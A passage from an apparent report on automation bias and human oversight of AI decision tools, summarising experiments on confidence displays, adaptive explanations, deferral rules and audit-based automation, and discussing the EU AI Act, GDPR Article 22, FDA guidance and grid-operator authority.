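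### Showing how confident the system is

A system can display a confidence score with each recommendation so that people check the doubtful ones. The scores are calibrated if they match the share of cases in which the system is right. Of 100 cases that a calibrated sepsis model scores at 0.8, about 80 should turn out to be sepsis.

Calibration alone does not make a risk score useful. If 15% of the payments in a review band are fraudulent, a model that gives every payment a 15% risk is perfectly calibrated but does not help an analyst choose between them. Even if a more informative calibrated model gives 100 payments an 80% risk, about 20 of them will be legitimate, and the score does not show the analyst which ones.

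A dermatologist needs to know how accurate her own judgement is before she can act on the software's confidence figure. Suppose she sees 200 lesions. The software is 80% confident about 100 of them and 55% confident about the rest, and both figures are calibrated. If she is right 70% of the time in both groups, she should follow the software in the first group and her own judgement in the second. That gives 80 + 70 = 150 right answers, compared with 135 from always following the software and 140 from always ignoring it.

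But lesions that are hard for the software may be even harder for her. If she gets 85 right in the first group and 50 in the second, the same rule gives 80 + 50 = 130 correct, fewer than the 135 she would get by always following the software or always ignoring it. She should instead follow the software only when it is unsure, which gives 85 + 55 = 140. Few doctors have the records to know which situation they are in.

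A low confidence score helps users who can act on it, such as a physician who can order another test or a fraud analyst who can pass a payment to a senior colleague. It is of little use to someone who must accept or reject the recommendation within seconds.

Experiments have found little benefit from showing the AI's confidence alone. In the meal experiment, a note giving the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure made no significant difference compared with an explanation alone. Raees and Papangelis also list showing uncertainty among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

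The radiologists at Mars saw a confidence figure for every finding, and a red triangle if it was 60% or more. Fogliato and colleagues estimated how much more often the radiologists reported a finding when its confidence was just above the 60% threshold than when it was just below. The difference was 24 percentage points for those who saw the AI's output from the start and 11 for those who gave their own answer first. The instructions explained that the figures were not exact probabilities, but a finding at 60% is still hardly more certain than one at 59%, so the triangle seems to have influenced the first group more than the number did.

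### A traffic light from other language models

Displaying confidence is harder with language models because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, developers still struggle to compute a reliable measure of it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) used other models to estimate confidence. Their preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, reports a randomized trial with 72 physicians who had completed AI training. Each physician worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

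Physicians in the trial's treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each recommendation, they also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average rating from three other language models. The control group saw only the recommendations. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and the treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

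The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it can make a physician more or less trusting but can't help her pick out the wrong recommendations. The traffic light could do that, but the physicians saw both together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The 7.6 points are also an average over right and wrong recommendations, and a physician may have done better on the wrong ones while doubting some of the right ones.

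How well the traffic light would work in a hospital depends on whether the models make different mistakes. When researchers insert an error into one model's answer, the other three may easily detect it. But if all four models make the same mistake on an unusual case, the light could be green for a wrong diagnosis, and a physician might check it less than she would without the light.

### Adapting the screen to the user's trust

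*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested changing the interface only when a person's trust was very high or very low. Participants answered 30 questions with an assistant. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw the assistant's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned whether their answers and the assistant's were right, and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions, while doctors, who were recruited online, diagnosed written cases.

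When people initially disagreed with the assistant, their trust in it correlated strongly (0.80 to 0.95) with how often they switched to its answer. The correlations are this high partly because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped decisions by trust score and compared the groups' averages, which removes most of the variation between people. They don't mean that a trust score can predict an individual decision nearly that well.

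The doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The adaptive assistant gave an explanation supporting its answer when the user's trust was below 5, and one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Both doctors and laypeople made better decisions with these explanations when their trust was in those ranges. Most of the experiments used a simulated assistant with a fixed accuracy, but one test with laypeople used a real language model, Llama 3.1. The table covers the questions in that test on which the person and the model initially disagreed.

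| | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice rejected when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers right when trust was below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

At these extremes of trust, over-reliance and under-reliance together fell from 83.5% to 68.2%. People would not lower this total just by following all advice more often or less often, so the fall suggests that they became better at telling right advice from wrong.

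Showing the same kind of explanation on every question worked less well. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations became less accurate, perhaps because they saw persuasive arguments for wrong diagnoses more often. Always showing reasons for doubt also helped less, and people may have stopped reading them closely.

A 10-second pause after the advice reduced over-reliance among highly trusting laypeople, even without an explanation. When trust was low, a 10-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help. The message was also untrue, because the AI did no extra reasoning. The supporting explanations came with a 15-second wait, which could account for some of their benefit, but the failure of the "thinking" message suggests that waiting alone would not have been enough.

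The comparison at extreme trust is weaker evidence than an ordinary randomized comparison. An explanation on one question can change how much a person trusts the assistant on the next, so the people with trust above 8 may differ between the two groups. Each group also had only 20 doctors.

The method would be difficult to use at work. Participants learned the correct answer after every question, which rarely happens in a hospital or a fraud department. They also reported their trust 30 times. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of answers instead, but their best estimate had a correlation of only about 0.51 with the trust new participants reported.

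High trust is justified if the system is much more accurate than its user, as they acknowledge. In that case, an interface that shows arguments against the system's advice whenever trust is high could make decisions worse. An organisation could also use the method to persuade reluctant staff to accept more advice, whether or not the advice is sound.

### Explanations for clinicians

A 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations of AI output on 457 US hospital clinicians. The clinicians used written cases and chest X-rays to estimate whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind the model's output.

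| | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73% |
| --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations for a biased model highlighted areas irrelevant to the disease, which gave clinicians a reason to reject the advice. For the biased models, explanations made a difference of 2.3 points before rounding, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have helped somewhat, but most of the harm remained.

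This agrees with the review by Liu and colleagues, who conclude that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. The fraud analysts who saw lists of important inputs did not clearly benefit either.

The doctors in *Adjust for Trust* benefited from seeing reasons why a diagnosis might be wrong. A sentence such as "bronchitis is likely, but the symptoms could also indicate pneumonia" gives a doctor an alternative to check, whereas a highlighted area shows her what influenced the model but leaves her to work out whether the diagnosis fits the patient. The sentence also resembles a forcing step, because it makes her consider a second answer.

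The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that the type of explanation caused their different results. Jabbour and colleagues used images and biased models, while Srinivasan and Thomason used written symptoms and a calibrated simulated assistant, and showed explanations only at selected moments. A direct test would give two groups of clinicians the same wrong diagnoses, with highlighted areas for one group and reasons for doubt for the other.

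### Training people on the system's mistakes

The Pakistani trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* showed that general training in AI does not reliably protect physicians from wrong advice. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that their average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% when three of the six recommendations contained errors. It describes this as a drop of 14 percentage points, which may be a statistically adjusted figure, since the two scores differ by 11.6. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have made the drop smaller.

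Training could instead let people practise on mistakes that their own system makes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried something similar in a 2008 laboratory experiment, in which 24 people supervised a simulated process-control system while software diagnosed faults for them. Participants who encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly than the others did, though not always thoroughly enough. This is promising because checking can expose wrong advice without making people reject right advice. However, checking takes time, and the experiment did not involve professional operators.

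A simpler option is to tell people where the system does badly. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in experiments with 225 participants, using fake review detection and the classification of satellite images and birds. They told people how accurate an AI was on particular kinds of case. This information could make people's decisions more accurate by helping them notice the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it did well. A single accuracy figure for the whole system can't do both. However, the participants were not professionals, and a warning about one kind of case is useful only if users can recognise such cases.

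To do the same with a sepsis model, a hospital would have to search its own records for the kinds of patients the model often gets wrong, for example those just out of surgery. It would also have to choose carefully how many errors to include in the training. Radiologists flagged more mammograms in a test where half the women had cancer, and a course in which half the recommendations are wrong could likewise teach nurses to reject too many good ones. Real errors are rare enough that a realistic mix would need a great many cases, so it might be better for staff to practise intensively on errors and then be told how often they occur at work. The hospital would have to repeat the exercise whenever the supplier changed the model, because the new version would make different mistakes.

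## Who may decide: the division of authority between system and person

Even with better screens and training, a person still has to judge every case while seeing the system's advice. An organisation can instead divide the cases, so that the software decides some alone and a person decides the rest. The merchant's fraud software, for example, already approves or rejects most payments itself and leaves only those in the review band to analysts.

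### Sending a case to whoever is less likely to be wrong

A deferral rule passes a case to a person instead of letting the system act on it. A review band defers the payments the model is least certain about, whether or not an analyst would do any better on them. In "learning to defer", developers train the rule on past cases for which they know the right answer, the model's answer and the person's answer.

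For a case *x*, let e_M(x) be the probability that the model is wrong and e_H(x) the probability that the person is wrong. If the person has unlimited time, the rule defers whenever e_H(x) is smaller than e_M(x). If her time is limited, it defers only when her advantage exceeds some price λ:

e_M(x) − e_H(x) > λ

The organisation raises λ until the deferred cases fit the time its staff have. Suppose four payments arrive.

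| Payment | Chance the model is wrong | Chance the analyst is wrong | Analyst's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5% | 10% | −5 points |
| B | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| C | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| D | 45% | 50% | −5 points |

On average, the model alone would make 1.2 mistakes and the analyst alone 0.95. With λ at zero, the rule sends her payments B and C, and the expected number of mistakes falls to 0.85. If she has time for only one payment, setting λ to 0.2 sends her only C, and the expected number is 0.95, the same as if she had judged all four. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would send her D instead, and the expected number would be 1.25, higher than for the model alone.

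The analyst's error rate is the hard part to estimate. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, point out that the usual methods of training a deferral rule need every expert to label the whole training set, which meant 8,000 images each for a set of skin lesions. In their alternative, the model lists every diagnosis it rates as plausible. If there is only one, the model decides; otherwise the case goes to the expert with the best record of telling those diagnoses apart. This took 840 labels per expert and was more accurate than the trained rules with two of the three models tested, although the skin experts were simulated.

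How readily the system should defer to a person also changes during the day. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which each deferred case delays all those behind it, so the system should defer less as the queue grows. It should defer more when its predictions become less reliable. Both can happen at once. Beyond a certain point, no deferral rule can keep errors acceptable without the queue growing indefinitely, and the organisation then needs more staff or fewer cases.

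### People who get tired

Most deferral rules assume that a person is as accurate at the end of a shift as at the start. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead assume that accuracy rises briefly while the person warms up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. After the peak, accuracy following *n* deferred cases is

w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

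where *k* sets how steep the decline is and *m* is the point at which it is steepest. With a peak of 100%, a floor of 70%, *k* = 0.1 and *m* = 37.5, the person is right 98% of the time after 10 cases and 73% after 60. If the model is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of case, the system should defer such a case early in the session and keep it later on.

Each deferral now leaves the person less attention for later cases, so the rule has to take those cases into account. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning over whole sessions, with upper and lower limits on the person's workload. Averaged over different divisions of the work, accuracy was 84.1% on images of colon tissue, compared with 83.2% for the best rule that ignored fatigue. On everyday photographs, it was 74.0% compared with 71.0%.

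All the people in these tests were simulated, though one test copied a fatigue pattern from real radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. The model treats every case as equally tiring, although deferral tends to send people the difficult ones. It also leaves out breaks, which might help a tired radiologist more than handing hard cases to software would.

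### Authority that depends on fresh audits

When software defers some cases to people, nobody checks the cases it keeps. An old estimate of its error rate is a weak safeguard because fraudsters change their methods. In the single-author preprint *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proposes that software should not act on a fraud score until recent random audits support it. Until then, the software should use the score only to sort payments for the analysts.

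In each period, such as a day, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The system picks payments for audit at random, each with the same known probability.
2. It uses only those earlier audits whose true outcome has arrived by now.
3. For each possible rule, such as "approve everything that scores below 0.04", it counts the audits and the errors among them and works out their average age.
4. It calculates a cautious upper limit for the rule's error rate and adds an allowance for how much fraud may have changed since the audits. It authorises the rule only if the total is within the limit that the manager has set.
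5. It adopts the authorised rules that automate the most approvals and the most refusals. If no rule passes, it switches off automatic approval, automatic refusal or both.
6. If the two chosen rules overlap, it keeps automatic approval and switches off automatic refusal.
7. Everything else goes to analysts, and audits of automated payments count towards the same workload.

The check in step 4 is

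upper limit + (*L* × average age of the audits) ≤ permitted error rate

where *L* is the fastest rise in the error rate that the manager considers possible. In one example, the permitted rate of fraud among approved payments is 2%. The system has 6,643 audits with 85 frauds, or 1.28%, and the cautious upper limit is 1.906%. If *L* is zero, the rule passes. The audits are 15.21 days old on average, so if the manager thinks fraud could rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, the total is 2.058% and the rule fails. The system then has to fall back on a narrower rule or leave the payments to analysts.

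The manager cannot learn what *L* should be from data, however much data there is. Two worlds could have identical records up to this morning, yet every payment the software approves today could be honest in one and fraudulent in the other. Because the records are the same, the software approves the same payments in both worlds, and in the second every approval is wrong. Deng uses this argument to prove that no procedure can guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how fast fraud can change.

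The procedure worked through three sets of past transactions with simulated audits. The table assumes no change in fraud (*L* = 0).

| Transactions | Share audited | Automated | Reviewed by people | Fraud among approved (limit) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online purchases | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 1.38% (2%) |
| European card payments | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 0.013% (0.1%) |
| Bitcoin transactions | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 1.93% (2%) |

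The automated and reviewed shares add up to more than 100% because people also audit some automated payments. More auditing can reduce the share people have to review. For online purchases, people had to review 27.0% of payments when 5% were audited, because the system had too little evidence to automate more. They had to review 23.2% when 10% were audited and 37.6% when 30% were.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that fraud stays the same. If the manager allows for a daily rise in the error rate of 2.5% of its limit (0.05 percentage points for online purchases), automation of those purchases falls from 84.4% to 5.4%. But in a test with error rates slightly above the limit, a manager who allowed for only half the true change authorised unsafe rules up to 61% of the time, compared with 4% for one who allowed for all of it.

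Fixing the rule once and never updating it led to less review work in two of the three datasets, so the benefit of fresh audits is the safeguard they provide, not a reduction in work. The simulation also assumes that every audit reveals the truth, whereas real analysts make mistakes and may be unable to determine whether a refused payment was fraudulent.

### What the EU's AI Act expects of the overseer

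Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current to 27 July 2026, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. The article does not mention under-reliance, though the dermatologists who ignored nearly all good advice also made avoidable mistakes.

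Awareness may not help much, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many patients a nurse looks after. Article 26(2) covers part of this gap by making the organisation using the system responsible for the overseer's competence, training, authority and support, as *EU AI Act human oversight* explains.

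The strictest rule in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The article does not require a second person to check a diagnosis or a benefit decision.

Whether Article 14 applies depends on the use. The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, set the dates.

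| Use | Position under the Act | High-risk duties start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic software | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Electricity supply | High-risk if it is a safety component | 2 December 2027 |
| Public benefits | High-risk if it evaluates eligibility or is used to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits | 2 December 2027 |
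| Detecting financial fraud | Exempt from the entry on credit scoring | None under that entry |

The duties for uses listed in Annex III, which include electricity and benefits, were originally due in August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the 2028 date for regulated products. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* says listed systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities that use such systems have until August 2030 to comply. A benefits agency could therefore run an old model for almost four more years without meeting the duties.

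For electricity, much depends on what counts as a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, excludes software that warns a control room of a coming outage, on the grounds that the operator makes the decision, other safeguards exist, and a false warning does not cause an outage. This reasoning overlooks missed warnings, such as those before the 2003 blackout. The same page classes software as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability, but not if it detects anomalies for an operator to check. A tool that does both is hard to classify. GridOptions, which proposes plans and leaves the switching to people, would probably not count as high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that only the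 EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

The exemption for financial fraud does not cover benefit fraud. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists systems that help determine whether people are entitled to their benefits. The Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence a decision, but AKOS's *High risk AI systems*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, as Rotterdam's ranking of welfare recipients did. An agency using such a system therefore cannot claim the exemption by arguing that its model only picks whom to investigate.

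### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

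In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Under SCHUFA's reading, the woman would have had no effective remedy, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA did not have to explain a decision it had not made.

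The judgment makes reliance on a score a legal question. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, but the Court of Justice did not say how much influence is too much. A high rate of agreement between a loan officer and the score doesn't answer that question, since a careful officer may reach the same answers independently. The bank would need some record of her own assessment to show that she did. The ruling concerned contracts, so its effect on a risk flag at a benefits agency is less certain, but an official who suspends benefits whenever a flag appears is in much the same position as a bank that refuses loans because of poor scores.

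### Whether a clinician can review the advice

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software for health professionals is not a medical device, so its maker does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and is not meant to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images, so software that reads mammograms is a device even if it explains its results well.

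The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, asks makers to describe the software's logic, data and testing in plain language. Software that advises on time-critical decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, generally counts as a device because a clinician has no time to review the advice. The revision is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

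The test concerns what the software allows clinicians to do, which they may not do in practice. In the apartment experiment, being able to read the pricing formula did not help people correct its mistake. An explanation of the logic may help a physician notice that the software lacks an important fact, but it can't replace the experience with patients on which TREWS users based their trust.

### The authority of grid operators

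North American reliability rules allow only operators who have passed a certification exam to fill the real-time posts that control the high-voltage grid. These operators can instruct power plants and other companies to act, and the recipients must comply unless the action would be unsafe, damage equipment or break the law. A software recommendation is not binding until an operator adopts it.

Machines have authority to act where people are too slow. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second, and other devices automatically cut off customers if the grid's frequency falls too far. Engineers exercise their judgement before an emergency, when they set and test the rules these devices follow.

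Formal authority does little to help an operator who is afraid to use it. The task force on the 2003 blackout recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation if they cut off customers under approved guidelines. An operator who rejects a recommender's plan may need similar protection, because if her own plan fails, she has to explain why she ignored the recommender, while a colleague who followed a bad plan can blame it.

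### Whether a person in the loop corrects errors

The AI Act, the GDPR and the US test all assume that a person who can step in will correct at least some of the system's mistakes. This is most plausible when she has information that the model lacks, as when the TenneT operator discovered that a facility had declared the wrong output. A benefits official can likewise ask a claimant how often her employer pays her. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also supports the assumption for people who are better at the task than the AI.

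But a person often has neither the information nor the time to correct anything. Suppose a benefits official receives 60 flagged files in an eight-hour day, and each takes an hour to check against the employer's pay records. She can check at most eight files properly, yet her name is on all 60 decisions. If the flags are wrong, the agency can say that a trained official reviewed every case. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because she takes the blame for a system she had little control over.

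Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm by making flawed systems seem safe. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes his alternative, institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify its system, evaluate it and submit it to democratic review. Green also wants agencies to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. These requirements put responsibility on the people who choose the model, the staffing and the deadlines. Officials would still be needed, because even a sound system makes mistakes in individual cases and somebody has to hear the appeals.

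An agency could get such evidence by slipping files with known errors into the official's normal workload and counting how many she catches, along with how many correct flags she rejects. It would have to keep any action on these files from affecting claimants. If she catches 2 errors out of 20, the agency can't yet honestly count her review as a safeguard. It can give her more time and better records and test again, or it can stop acting on the flags.
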